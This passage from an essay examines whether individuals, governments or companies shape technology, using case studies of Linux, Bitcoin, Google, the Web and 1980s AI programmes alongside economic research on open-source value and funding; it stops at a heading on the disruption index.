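Torvalds had released Linux before BSDI sold anything, so this lawsuit cannot be the reason Linux exists, though people sometimes say it is. The lawsuit may have helped Linux to overtake Berkeley's version. *History of FreeBSD*, a forum article, says the case stalled Berkeley's version for several years because people were afraid of getting involved. McKusick describes a smaller effect. Two groups of volunteers, NetBSD and FreeBSD, formed around Jolitz's system during the case, and he calls the delay from rebuilding on the approved code short-term.

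The project's problems were not only legal. Jolitz had a full-time job and could not keep up with the corrections people sent him. A note printed alongside the *Meta* interview attributes the long gap since his last release to a closed development process and "conflicting visions". Torvalds had noticed three incompatible drivers for the keyboard and screen, and thought people were duplicating one another's work because releases were slow. He was publishing new versions of Linux much more often. Neither man had a large budget or a secret idea, so Torvalds's advantage was mostly in management.

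Without Linux, PC users would probably have had a good free Unix by the middle of 1994, less than three years after Torvalds's first release. They might have had one sooner, because many of the volunteers who improved Linux could have worked on 386BSD instead. The GNU project was also writing its own kernel, the Hurd, but it has never been widely used. If the benefit of Linux is b a year, its counterfactual impact on the supply of free operating systems is therefore at most about 3b, even though billions of devices run it today.

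That estimate assumes the substitute would have been equally good, but its licence might have made it worse. Torvalds's original licence forbade anyone to charge for copies, because he was a poor student who resented the price of MINIX. User groups then asked whether they could at least recover the cost of copying disks. In early 1992 he switched to the GNU project's licence, which allows people to charge but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on its source code. Berkeley's licence, however, lets a company keep its changes secret, and Apple has built closed products partly on Berkeley code.

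Competing companies may have found it easier to work together on Linux because its licence prevented any of them from selling a closed version of shared improvements. If so, Linux changed how the industry develops software, and the effect lasted beyond 1994. But companies also contribute to FreeBSD, whose licence allows closed versions, so it's hard to tell how much the Linux licence mattered.

### From hobby to payroll

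In 1997 Torvalds moved to California to work for Transmeta, a processor design company, under a contract that let him work on Linux in office hours. He avoided companies that sold Linux because working for one would have made him look partial. He later moved to the Open Source Development Labs, an organisation funded by companies that became part of the Linux Foundation. Around that time, IBM promised to put roughly a billion dollars into Linux. Torvalds told the Computer History Museum that he had been wrong to doubt the promise, because IBM assigned many engineers to the work.

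Linux is thus a clear case of absorption. Company staff write most of the changes and now also decide which to accept. In Corbet's figures for the February 2026 release, maintainers at Meta, Google and Intel gave about 31% of the approvals that came from someone other than the author, and people with no employer gave 1.6%. Employers also pay most of the cost of maintaining Linux, through their contributors' salaries, while the Linux Foundation pays little of it. In 2025 the foundation spent $8.4 million on the kernel, out of forecast total spending of just under $285 million, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*.

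### Bitcoin

Bitcoin had even less institutional help at the start. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto posted a design for electronic money to a cryptography mailing list in October 2008 and released working software in January 2009. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, so an employer may have paid for Nakamoto's time, but there is no good evidence of a sponsor. The equipment cost very little because early users ran the software on ordinary PCs.

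People can copy digital money, so something has to stop them from spending the same coin twice. A bank can do this by keeping the accounts, but then everyone has to trust the bank. Nakamoto's solution, Bitcoin, lets every participant hold a copy of the accounts. Computers compete to add the next page by solving a puzzle that takes a great deal of guessing, and the winner receives new coins. To rewrite an old page, someone would have to redo the guessing for that page and every later one, faster than everyone else put together.

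Most of Bitcoin's parts were already public. Nakamoto cited Hashcash, Adam Back's 1997 scheme for deterring junk email by making senders do a small computation, and b-money, Wei Dai's 1998 proposal for electronic money. Nakamoto also used a method of time-stamping documents by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who worked at a laboratory owned by American telephone companies. The puzzle uses a mathematical function designed by the US National Security Agency. As with Linux, one person's program drew on corporate and state research, but in this case nobody had organised that research with anything like Bitcoin in mind.

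Earlier electronic money schemes had failed or had never been built. David Chaum's company DigiCash, which needed banks to issue its money, went bankrupt in 1998. Nick Szabo described bit gold, a scheme close to Bitcoin, but did not build it. Every technical part of Bitcoin was available by about 2001, but nobody released a working system for another seven years. Byrnes therefore listed Bitcoin among the rare breakthroughs that somebody could have made much earlier.

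Bitcoin is therefore a stronger example than Linux of one person changing when a technology arrived. A close substitute for Linux was months from release, whereas no known rival to Bitcoin was close, and the delay without Nakamoto might have been five or ten years. Nakamoto's specific design choices may have lasted as well. The limit of 21 million coins still holds, and anyone who wants to raise it must persuade people who own coins to accept a larger supply. Bitcoin's influence was not necessarily beneficial. It gave people a way to send money that no bank or government could easily block, but it also gave extortionists a convenient way to collect ransoms, and mining uses as much electricity as some countries do.

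Nakamoto had stopped contributing by 2011. The Bitcoin Foundation, supported by companies and individual enthusiasts, paid the lead developer for a time and then ran short of money. In 2015 the MIT Media Lab took on three of the main developers. Companies that trade or build on Bitcoin and non-profits that pass on donations now support much of the full-time work. Organisations have therefore absorbed Bitcoin's development too, though no single company or foundation is as central to it as the large technology firms are to Linux.

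### Google

Google is a weaker example than the story of its start in a garage implies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the search engine as doctoral students at Stanford University. In their 1998 paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they credited a digital library project supported by DARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research. Brin also held an NSF fellowship. The first working version therefore came from a state programme. Officials paid for research on digital libraries and left the students free to choose a problem.

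In August 1998 Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote Page and Brin a cheque for $100,000. They raised about $1 million from him and a few other wealthy people, including Jeff Bezos. In June 1999 two venture capital firms invested $25 million. Google was therefore funded by individuals for less than a year, after its state-funded beginning and before venture capital. Advertising has since paid for nearly everything, including the research in which Google employees invented the transformer in 2017.

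Google's main idea was to rank a web page by how many other pages link to it, giving more weight to links from pages that themselves rank highly. Others had similar ideas at almost the same time. Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu, built a search engine that ranked pages by their links in 1996, and Jon Kleinberg developed another link-based method while visiting IBM. Established rivals such as AltaVista and Excite had many more users than Google in 1998. Excite turned down a chance to buy Google's technology for less than $1 million.

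Better web search would therefore have arrived within a few years anyway. The private investors' money probably changed which company came to dominate it. Their million dollars let Page and Brin keep their company independent when the obvious alternative was to sell it. But that money would have bought nothing without the research that taxpayers had already financed. Stanford owned the patent on the ranking method and received shares that it later sold for more than $300 million.

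### The Web and its first popular browser

The World Wide Web began much as Linux did, except that its author, Tim Berners-Lee, drew a salary from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund. In March 1989 he proposed a system of linked documents to help the laboratory keep track of information as staff came and went. His manager, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on the proposal and let him buy a computer and spend time on the idea, though CERN never made it a large official programme. By the end of 1990 Berners-Lee had a working server and browser, and a colleague, Robert Cailliau, was helping him win support.

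The state funded this project, but its budget and staff were as small as a hobby's. It supports the claim that one or two people can change the course of technology, and it shows that they can do so inside a large institution. They need a manager who has some money to spare and doesn't ask for a detailed plan.

The Web had rivals. Ted Nelson had been working on Xanadu, a far more ambitious system of linked documents, since 1960, but even several years of support from the software company Autodesk did not produce a finished product. The University of Minnesota released Gopher, which organised documents into menus, in 1991, and for a while it was more popular than the Web. In early 1993 the university announced that it would charge some users of its server software. That April, CERN gave up its rights to the Web's code, so anyone could use it for free. Many people then chose the Web, partly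 because they feared Gopher would become expensive.

Some way of browsing documents over the internet would have become common in the 1990s without Berners-Lee, but it might have looked different, and the differences would have lasted. Berners-Lee has said that the two slashes in every web address were unnecessary, but it is far too late to remove them. Companies now pay for most browser development and provide much of the income of the World Wide Web Consortium, which Berners-Lee founded in 1994 to agree on standards.

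The Web spread beyond universities and laboratories with a browser called Mosaic. Marc Andreessen, a student with a part-time job, and Eric Bina, a staff programmer, wrote it at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a centre that got most of its money from the NSF. They released the first version in January 1993. It was easy to install, showed pictures on the same page as text and soon ran on Windows and Macintosh computers. Four students at the Helsinki University of Technology had released an earlier graphical browser, Erwise, in 1992, but stopped when they found no money to continue. The Illinois programmers had wages, and colleagues who could adapt Mosaic to other machines.

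In April 1994 Andreessen founded the company that became Netscape with Jim Clark, who had made a fortune from the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Clark put in about $3 million of his own money, and they hired most of the people who had written Mosaic. The company wrote its browser from scratch, but its programmers had learned how to do so at taxpayers' expense. Netscape raised venture capital within months and sold shares to the public in August 1995.

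Somebody would have sold a good browser without Netscape. Another firm, Spyglass, had a licence to Mosaic, and Microsoft based Internet Explorer on that code. Microsoft gave its browser away until few people had a reason to buy Netscape's, and AOL took over Netscape in 1999. Netscape's lasting influence came from JavaScript, a programming language that Brendan Eich wrote there in about ten days in May 1995. Nearly every website still uses it, and a browser that dropped it couldn't display most of the Web properly. Eich was working for a well-funded company by then, so JavaScript doesn't belong wholly to the individually funded stage.

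### Two large state programmes in AI

CERN and the NSF let people pursue their own ideas. In the 1980s the Japanese and American governments also tried to build specific kinds of intelligent machines.

| | Fifth Generation project | Strategic Computing Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | DARPA |
| Years | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 |
| Cost | about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) | about $1 billion |
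| Aim | computers that reason by logic, understand language and run many processors at once | machine intelligence for a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval battle management |
| Result | working parallel machines with few users | advances in components, no general machine intelligence |

The Japanese ministry set up a new institute in Tokyo, with researchers on loan from the country's main electronics companies. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. His staff built machines with hundreds of processors that could make such deductions very quickly. But by 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted special ones, and handwritten rules had turned out to be a poor way to capture common sense or everyday language. The ministry eventually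 offered the software free to anyone, but it attracted little interest.

American officials launched the Strategic Computing Initiative partly from fear of the Japanese plan. Its driverless vehicle could follow a test road by the mid-1980s, at first at walking pace, but was easily confused by shadows and changing light, and DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes managers who hoped to develop chips, software and applications at the same time and join them later. The parts never came together as planned, but some proved useful separately. The programme supported speech recognition and early self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, and people from the university later worked on the driverless cars of the 2000s.

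These two programmes look like good evidence for the view, which Yudkowsky partly stated in 2011, that governments succeed when they fund long-term research and fail when they direct large projects towards a set goal. Both programmes missed their goals, whereas the Web and Google's ranking method came from people whom nobody had told what to build.

Berkeley Unix is an exception to this pattern, because the state directed it in almost every sense. DARPA's second contract listed the features the agency wanted, and a steering committee that included its contract monitor met twice a year to guide the design. Berkeley also had a deadline, and it postponed some parts of the system so that it could release the rest only a few months late. The project produced some of the most widely used software of its time.

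The difference probably lies in how much anyone understood at the start. Berkeley's programmers knew what a file system was, had a working prototype of the network code, and heard quickly from hundreds of users when something was slow. Fuchi and the managers at DARPA needed discoveries that nobody had made, so they could not divide up the work in advance as Berkeley's programmers could. Large budgets then made it harder to change course, because whole laboratories depended on the original plan.

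Even so, two failures can't establish much about governments, since privately funded attempts at the same ideas did no better. American companies that built special computers for AI collapsed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Cyc, the store of hand-written knowledge, began at a research consortium funded by companies. No company or hobbyist built a machine with common sense in those years either. It is also unfair to compare the two programmes with only the best results of undirected research, because the NSF has paid for many thousands of projects that never led to anything like Google.

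### Projects that nobody remembers

The same bias affects the case for individuals, which rests on famous successes such as Linux and Bitcoin. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald advised the American military on where to put armour on bombers. He realised that the holes in returning aircraft showed where a plane could survive being hit, because planes hit elsewhere had not come back. People who study only successful software make the mistake he avoided. They may notice that the founders were stubborn, worked alone and ignored expert advice, without knowing how many failed founders did the same.

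386BSD is a useful comparison because it closely resembled Linux. One programmer, Jolitz, completed it for the same kind of machine in almost the same months, and he started with far more finished code. His project ended within a few years, though FreeBSD and NetBSD, which grew out of it, are still developed. Someone choosing between Linux and 386BSD in early 1992 could reasonably have picked 386BSD.

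Chandler, an open-source program for email, calendars and tasks, failed despite having a rich sponsor. Mitch Kapor, who had made his fortune with the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, committed $5 million of his own money to it in the early 2000s, aiming to improve on Microsoft Outlook. He hired experienced programmers and gave them freedom and time. Scott Rosenberg, a journalist who followed the team for three years, described in *Dreaming in Code* (2007) how they kept reopening basic design questions and struggled to decide what they were making. Kapor withdrew in early 2008. By the time version 1.0 came out that August, many people kept their calendars on free websites. Kapor had removed the usual obstacles of impatient investors and lack of money, so neither can have caused the failure.

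In a 2007 study, Robert English and Charles Schweik classified 107,747 projects on SourceForge, then the main website for sharing open-source software. About 35% had been abandoned before a first release and another 28% after one but before they became established. Only 15% had clearly succeeded, and the rest were too recent or too uncertain to judge. They set a low standard for success: roughly, three releases of something that at least a few people found useful.

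Popular projects fare better, but they are still fragile. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, which replaced SourceForge as the usual place to publish code. At some point, 16% of the projects had lost all the developers they most depended on. New people took over in only 41% of those cases.

These figures overstate the waste somewhat. Someone who registers a project for a university course and drops it at the end of term has not lost much, and a small program may need no new releases because it is finished. The figures also include projects that companies started, but they give some idea of the odds. If ten of the projects that English and Schweik classified had gone on to matter as much as Linux, which is a generous guess, the chance for any one of them would have been about one in 11,000. No comparable register exists of every project that governments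 and companies have begun and dropped, so nobody can tell from these counts whether individuals fail more often than governments and companies do.

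## What economists have measured: the value of open source and the effects of public and venture money

A donor needs to know how much a successful project is worth, as well as how likely it is to succeed. Economists normally value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open-source software usually has no price, and nobody knows the quantity, because anyone can copy the code without telling its developers. Companies clearly use a lot of it. Hoffmann (2025), in *Public property as an economic factor*, cites figures from the software firm Synopsys, which found open-source components in 96% of the codebases it examined and an average of 526 in each application.

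### Writing the code again

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to fill both gaps in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. They used the cost of paying programmers to write the same code again in place of a price. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) describes the two datasets they combined to measure quantity. Census II comes from companies that scan their customers' products for other people's code, and covers tens of thousands of firms. BuiltWith records the software behind nearly nine million websites. Because both datasets record software in use, abandoned projects that no firm uses add nothing to the total.

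The calculation starts with the number of lines in each package. A standard formula turns this into working time, and wage data turn the time into a cost. The costs of all the packages add up to $4.15 billion, the cost of rewriting all the widely used code once. Hoffmann and his co-authors then multiplied each package's cost by the number of firms that use it, which gives a total of $8.8 trillion, the cost if every firm had to rewrite every package it uses. The first figure has a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion, and the second $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Both ranges run from about 30% to 150% of the central figure, as we would expect if programmers' pay were the main uncertainty.

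The formula for working time belongs to a family called COCOMO, which engineers developed to estimate the cost of commercial software. *Measuring Woody* applies an early version to Debian 3.0, a large collection of free programs built around Linux. The formula estimates effort in person-months as 2.4 × L^1.05, where L is the number of lines in thousands. Debian had about 105 million lines, and applying the formula to each package separately gives 26,836 person-years of work. At an average salary of $56,286, multiplied by 2.4 for overheads, that work would cost $3.6 billion. Treating Debian as one program would raise the estimate by almost 40%, because the formula assigns more effort per line to larger programs.

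For a program of 10,000 lines, the same formula gives about 27 person-months. Torvalds wrote the first 10,000 lines of Linux in about six. One unusually fast programmer doesn't refute a formula meant for averages, but the replacement cost of a small project may be several times what its founder spent.

The estimated cost of rewriting one collection of programs from the early 2000s is nearly as high as that of rewriting all the widely used open-source code of 2020. This is probably because Hoffmann and his co-authors looked at the building blocks of applications and websites, which leaves out most of an operating system. Their $4.15 billion is therefore too low as a figure for open source as a whole.

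Lines of code are also a crude measure of work. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) objects that such estimates ignore maintenance and non-technical labour. Miguel Ojeda changed more lines than anyone else in the February 2026 kernel release, but Corbet explains that he did so by adding a modified copy of an existing library. In the next release, Ethan Nelson-Moore ranked fourth after deleting a driver for obsolete network hardware. A formula based on the kernel's length would count the copied library as tens of thousands of lines of new work and the deletion as a loss.

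### What the ratio of 2,100 means

Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,100. Both sums contain the same costs, so this ratio is the average number of firms that use a package, weighted by each package's cost. It measures how widely firms reuse code. It doesn't measure what the developers changed, because it would be the same if an identical package had been a week away from release.

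Suppose a programmer writes a package that would cost $50,000 to replace, and 10,000 firms use it. Its demand-side value, which is what the firms would spend if each had to replace it separately, is $500 million. But suppose somebody else would have published an equally good package a year later, and each firm would have spent $1,000 on a workaround in the meantime. The programmer's counterfactual impact is then $10 million, which is 2% of the demand-side value but still 200 times the cost of writing the package.

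Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, similarly objects that if open source disappeared, companies would not each rewrite everything, because other companies would start selling replacements. Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, points to an appendix of the working paper that covers the case of a single firm rewriting each package and charging for it. He takes the result to be only $177 million, and concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra without open source. The working paper's headline estimate is that they would spend 3.5 times the $3.4 trillion they spent on software in 2020.

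Whitacre is right about the thought experiment, but the total cost would almost certainly be more than $177 million. Sellers would have to recover at least the $4.15 billion that the code costs to write, which is about 0.1% of what companies spent on software, and a seller without competitors would charge far more. The extra cost of a world without open source is therefore somewhere between a negligible share of the present software budget and several times that budget, depending mostly on how much sellers would compete.

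The $8.8 trillion is best read as a ceiling on what the firms in the data would lose without open source. A firm that lost a package could rewrite it, so its loss would be no more than the cost of rewriting, apart from the cost of delay. Often it could buy a substitute or do without. Hoffmann and his co-authors call their figure a likely underestimate because their data miss many users. They are right that the data are incomplete, but this doesn't show that the covered firms would have rewritten everything.

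### About 3,000 programmers

Hoffmann and his co-authors also found that 5% of developers, or about 3,000 people, created 96% of the demand-side value and 93% of the replacement cost. This is encouraging for people who believe in small groups, since a large technology company employs many times more engineers. Whitacre had assumed that a well-funded open-source community would need between 10,000 and 100,000 engineers, but after seeing the data he thought his estimate was probably ten times too high.

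If we divide the replacement cost equally among the 3,000, each wrote code that would cost about $1.3 million to replace, which is believable for a long career. Dividing the demand-side value the same way gives about $2.8 billion each. This figure is so much larger only because thousands of firms use the same code, so it would be a mistake to tell a donor that supporting one more programmer creates $2.8 billion.

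The 3,000 developers worked on many different packages, not as one team. A donor choosing in advance among all 60,000 developers (the total that 5% implies) would not have known which 3,000 to support.

The percentages also don't show who employed the 3,000 developers. They would be the same if all of them were volunteers or if all of them worked for Google. They also don't distinguish a founder who wrote the first version from an employee who took over ten years later, so they aren't enough to determine who deserves credit for starting the software.

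### What organisations pay

GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers asked organisations in 2024 what they contribute to open source. According to the summary of their *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, 159 respondents contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' labour. The researchers extrapolated this to $7.7 billion a year for all organisations active in open source.

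Other accounts, such as TechRadar's *Open source software is now a multi-billion dollar industry*, mention 501 respondents. Probably 501 people took the survey and only 159 gave enough detail for the researchers to value their organisation's contribution. Dividing the $1.7 billion among 159 organisations gives an average of $10.7 million, while dividing it among 501 gives $3.4 million. TechRadar puts the median at a little over half a million dollars, far below either average, so a few very large contributors supply most of the money.

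About $6 billion of the $7.7 billion belongs to organisations that did not supply figures, so the total depends heavily on whether the respondents were typical, and they probably were not. The Linux Foundation's public invitation to take part, *2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey*, asked for heads of engineering, senior executives and staff of open-source programme offices, which some companies set up to manage their use of free software. A company with such an office is likely to contribute more than one without. Respondents also knew more about their direct financial contributions than about their labour, as The Drop Times' *Organizations Invest $7.7 Billion Annually in Open Source Software, Survey Finds* notes, so the labour figure is less reliable, though it makes up much the larger part of the total.

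*Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) describes its goal as measuring "organization-driven investment", so the survey left out unpaid volunteers by design. The 86% therefore doesn't show that company employees do nearly all the work on open source. If, hypothetically, 200,000 volunteers each gave five hours a week for 48 weeks, and their time was worth $50 an hour, they would add $2.4 billion a year, or about a quarter of the combined total. No survey has established the real figure.

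Organisations apparently spend almost twice as much each year as it would cost to rewrite all the widely used packages in Hoffmann's data. Part of the gap comes from the kernel and other software missing from those data, and respondents may have exaggerated their spending. But some of it is probably upkeep, which isn't captured by counting lines of code. If upkeep is that expensive, individuals who can afford to start a program often won't be able to afford to maintain it.

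### Who changes the kernel

The Linux kernel is one of the few large projects with regular statistics on who employs its contributors. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) counted 225 known employers of contributors to the April 2026 release. Intel, Google, AMD, Red Hat and Qualcomm together supplied 37% of the changes. The table adds figures from *Some 6.11 development statistics* and a later report on version 6.15, both from LWN, the Linux news site where Corbet publishes his counts.

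| Kernel release | Intel, the largest known employer | No employer | Employer unknown | Last two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.11 (September 2024) | 14.7% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| 6.15 (May 2025) | 12.0% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 11.1% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| 7.0 (April 2026) | 10.8% | 4.2% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

Even if every contributor with an unknown employer were a volunteer, people without an employer would have made only about one in six of the changes in the April 2026 release. The table can't show whether employees also did some of their work outside working hours.

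The unknown group has grown along with the number of newcomers. In version 7.0, 489 people contributed for the first time, compared with roughly 300 in a typical earlier release. Corbet guesses that many of them use AI tools to find bugs and write fixes that they could not have produced alone, though only 31 changes carried the label that contributors should add when they use such a tool. Version 7.2, released in August 2026, had 2,652 developers, a record according to BayLibre, an engineering company that contributes to the kernel.

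Many newcomers soon leave, which limits how much they add to upkeep. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022 and found that 36% never contributed to a second release. Just under 20% were still active in 2025.

Approving changes is even more concentrated than writing them. Maintainers at five companies approved about half of the changes in Linux 6.11, and LWN says this had been true for years, though not always with the same companies. In the February 2026 release, two maintainers, Jakub Kicinski and Mark Brown, each approved more than 7% of the changes that other people had written. So a few individuals still have much influence over Linux, though usually as employees.

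Companies do much of this work for their own products. AMD contributed 17.2% of the changed lines in version 7.0 of the kernel, a large part of them in one driver for its graphics chips. If AMD stopped paying, its customers would suffer first, and the loss to the rest of the kernel would be smaller than AMD's share of the changed lines.

### Why companies pay for free software

In a survey that Henry Chesbrough of the University of California, Berkeley, led for the Linux Foundation (2023), almost two-thirds of companies thought the benefits of open source clearly exceeded its costs. But companies can use free software without paying for its development, so the foundation commissioned a later survey about contributing to open source. *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026) describes that survey.

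Their 567 respondents reported benefits of $3.60 for every dollar spent on contributing code and $2.40 for every dollar given directly. One reason is that a company that changes a program for its own use has to redo the change whenever a new version comes out, unless the project accepts the change and other people share the upkeep. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports that the average organisation keeps 86 private versions of open-source components and spends about 60 hours on each of them per release.

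These returns are respondents' own estimates, and people who believe in open source are more likely to answer. Respondents reported the highest return on any kind of contribution, $4.80 per dollar, for membership of an open-source foundation, which the Linux Foundation sells.

Boysel and Lawson also used a model based on records of who contributed what to estimate that the top 100 contributing organisations invested $3.9 billion in key projects between 2018 and 2025 and received $23.2 billion in benefits. That investment is about half a billion dollars a year, whereas 159 respondents to the earlier survey claimed $1.7 billion a year. The difference may be due to the model covering only key projects, but it is another reason to treat $7.7 billion as a rough guess.

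If companies really do get back more than they spend, that is enough to explain absorption, because once a program is useful enough, its corporate users have a financial reason to pay for its upkeep and to influence its plans. This reduces the burden on founders and donors, but it also means that a donor who pays for the upkeep of a commercially popular program may only be saving companies money. A program that matters mainly to schools, charities or independent researchers has fewer rich users to take it over, so a donation to it is more likely to pay for work that nobody else would fund.

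### A grant of $150,000

None of these figures measures the effect of funding a project that would otherwise not have had the money. The clearest evidence of that effect comes from small energy companies in the United States. The federal Small Business Innovation Research programme gives grants to small firms developing new technology. *Nurturing America’s Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as a bridge between academic grants, government purchasing and venture capital (money that professional investors put into young companies in return for shares).

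In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used the government's rankings of applicants for Department of Energy funding to compare firms just above the cut-off in each competition with firms just below it. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. A follow-up report for the department (2019) covers applications from 1995 to 2013.

An early-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, add that the grant increased the firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, by at least 30%. Revenue also rose. A hundred such grants cost $15 million and lead to nine more firms getting venture capital, or about $1.7 million per additional firm. Howell attributes the effect to firms using the money to build and test prototypes, and thinks the government's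 endorsement probably doesn't explain it.

A second grant of about $1 million, for firms that had already won the first, achieved much less. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell reports no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and she found signs of adverse selection, meaning firms with worse prospects were more likely to apply.

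Economists say that public money "crowds out" private money if investors would have paid for the same work anyway. On average, the first grants did not crowd out private money but attracted more of it. This partly supports the idea that individuals can shape technology, because a sum many wealthy people could afford can decide whether a young company survives, and timing matters more than size. But if private funders had reliably supplied that first $150,000, the firms just below the cutoff would have found the money elsewhere and the grants would have made little difference. Private funders in this field were leaving good projects unfunded, and the state stepped in.

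The effect was also larger for hardware firms than for software firms, according to slides on Howell's study published by the National Academies. That fits software's low cost of entry, so the headline figures probably overstate what a similar grant would do for a software project. The study also measures the effect on firms near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about the best applicants, who might have succeeded without help.

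### Defence budgets and public science

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen asked in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* whether larger state programmes discourage companies from doing their own research. A simple comparison would mislead because governments may give more to industries that are already growing, so the three economists used defence spending. A government that expects a war raises its defence research budget for reasons largely unrelated to the prospects of its chemical or electronics firms, and some industries always get a larger share of that budget than others. The economists could therefore use events outside an industry to predict how much public money it would receive.

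A study of industries in 26 rich countries and individual firms in France found that a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies there to increase their own research spending by roughly 5%. If the government had been spending $1 billion in an industry and companies $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would lead the companies to spend about $200 million more. Employment of researchers also rose, so the money did not go only into higher salaries for existing researchers. Private research in the same industry in other countries increased too.

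These results are evidence against the belief that companies would fill the gap if governments withdrew. But the private money they cover is corporate, so they don't show whether hobbyists or donors do more when the state spends more. Berkeley's publicly funded code clearly did help hobbyists such as Jolitz.

Lee Fleming and colleagues measured dependence on public research more directly in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (2019). They counted an American patent as relying on federal support if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal funding, or if it cited a federally funded patent or scientific paper. By the 2010s nearly a third of patents met this test, a much higher share than a few decades earlier.

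The count shows connections but does not test causation. A patent may cite a paper only because it was convenient or because a lawyer added it. But the count also misses dependence on things that patents rarely cite, such as the internet, and it covers very little open-source software, which people seldom patent.

In 2025, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues came closer to estimating what would have happened with less public funding in *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, scores applications before choosing which to fund. The researchers identified the lower-scoring grants that a 40% smaller budget would probably have excluded, then checked whether patents behind new medicines cited research from them. More than half of the medicines in their sample, all approved since 2000, had a patent that cited research from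 at least one of those grants. Some of that research would have happened anyway with other money. Still, the result suggests that lower-scoring projects can matter too, which fits Scherer and Harhoff's advice to support many projects.

### Venture capital and patents

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, tracked patents in twenty American industries over three decades. Industries where start-ups received more venture capital had more patents, but investors might have been following existing good ideas.

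In 1979 the US Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital. This helped to separate the two explanations, because much more money became available for reasons unrelated to any new invention. The extra money should have mattered most in industries that already attracted venture investors. Kortum and Lerner estimated that venture capital was responsible for about 8% of industrial innovations between 1983 and 1992, although it amounted to less than 3% of corporate spending on research and development. SSTI, an American organisation that supports regional innovation policy, reports that they found a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research.

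NBER's *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, gives 15% instead of the published 8%. At 15%, a venture dollar would be about six times as productive as a corporate one. The published figure is better to use, but the estimate is not very precise, since it fell by almost half between versions.

Start-ups may also patent more of what they invent because investors like to see patents. Kortum and Lerner checked this with 530 firms in one Massachusetts county. The venture-backed firms' patents received more citations from other patents, and the firms went to court over them more often, so the additional patents don't seem to have been worthless.

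Kortum and Lerner's study measured the effect of an extra dollar at the amounts investors were then spending. It did not prove that small companies innovate better than large ones, or show that replacing all corporate research with start-ups would triple the number of inventions. Many founders had also learned their skills in corporate or university laboratories, and some of the private money came from pension funds that a government decision had allowed to make such investments.

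Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation*, point out that venture capital reaches only a narrow range of technologies and that a small number of investors control much of the money. Free software that isn't meant to make money falls outside that range. Professional investors are therefore especially unlikely to fill gaps in government funding for shared software, which may greatly benefit the public without earning any profit.

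### When public bodies use free software and donors pay programmers

Governments can also support open source as customers. In 2012 France told its ministries to favour it when buying software. In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019), Frank Nagle compared France with similar countries and estimated that the policy led to as many as 600,000 additional contributions a year from French developers. Replacing that work would have cost roughly $20 million a year. The number of new French technology companies also grew faster. Private effort again increased along with public demand, but countries differ in so many ways that this comparison is less convincing than Howell's.

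The closest evidence on individual donations comes from GitHub Sponsors, a scheme launched in 2019 that lets people and companies send money to programmers they choose. Annamaria Conti and colleagues studied about 100,000 GitHub users in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023). Programmers who signed up became more productive after the launch, even though signing up brought no money by itself. Those who then received a sponsorship started fewer new projects and did less community work, such as helping others, but wrote no less code. The researchers suspect that payment weakened some programmers' original motives, but they estimate that the scheme had a positive effect overall.

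A fall in new projects isn't necessarily bad, because many sponsors pay programmers to maintain existing software. It is more of a problem for a donor who hopes to fund a new project as important as Linux. The sponsorships were also often small, and a few dollars a month may change how people feel about their work without giving them more time to do it. A donation large enough to let someone leave a job is closer to Howell's grants, and we can't judge from the GitHub results how well it would work.

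## Citation studies of small and large teams

Researchers have used citations to study whether a few people produce more original work than a large group, which spending figures can't show. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Other researchers have since disputed the result for papers, and in October 2026 two sociologists reported the opposite.

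### The disruption index

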